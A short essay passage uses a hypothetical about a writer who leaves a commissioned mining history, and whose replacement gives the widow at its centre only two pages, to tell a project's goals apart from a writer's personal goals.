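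Nobody can deliberately run most of these experiments on people and institutions, but they sometimes happen anyway when an editor changes jobs, publishers merge, or a writer falls ill. Suppose the writer leaves after two years, and the publisher hires somebody else to finish the manuscript. If the new author produces a competent history of mining in which the widow appears on two pages, then the contract and the publisher maintained the goal of a book on mining. Telling the widow's life was the writer's own goal, which the project lost when she left.
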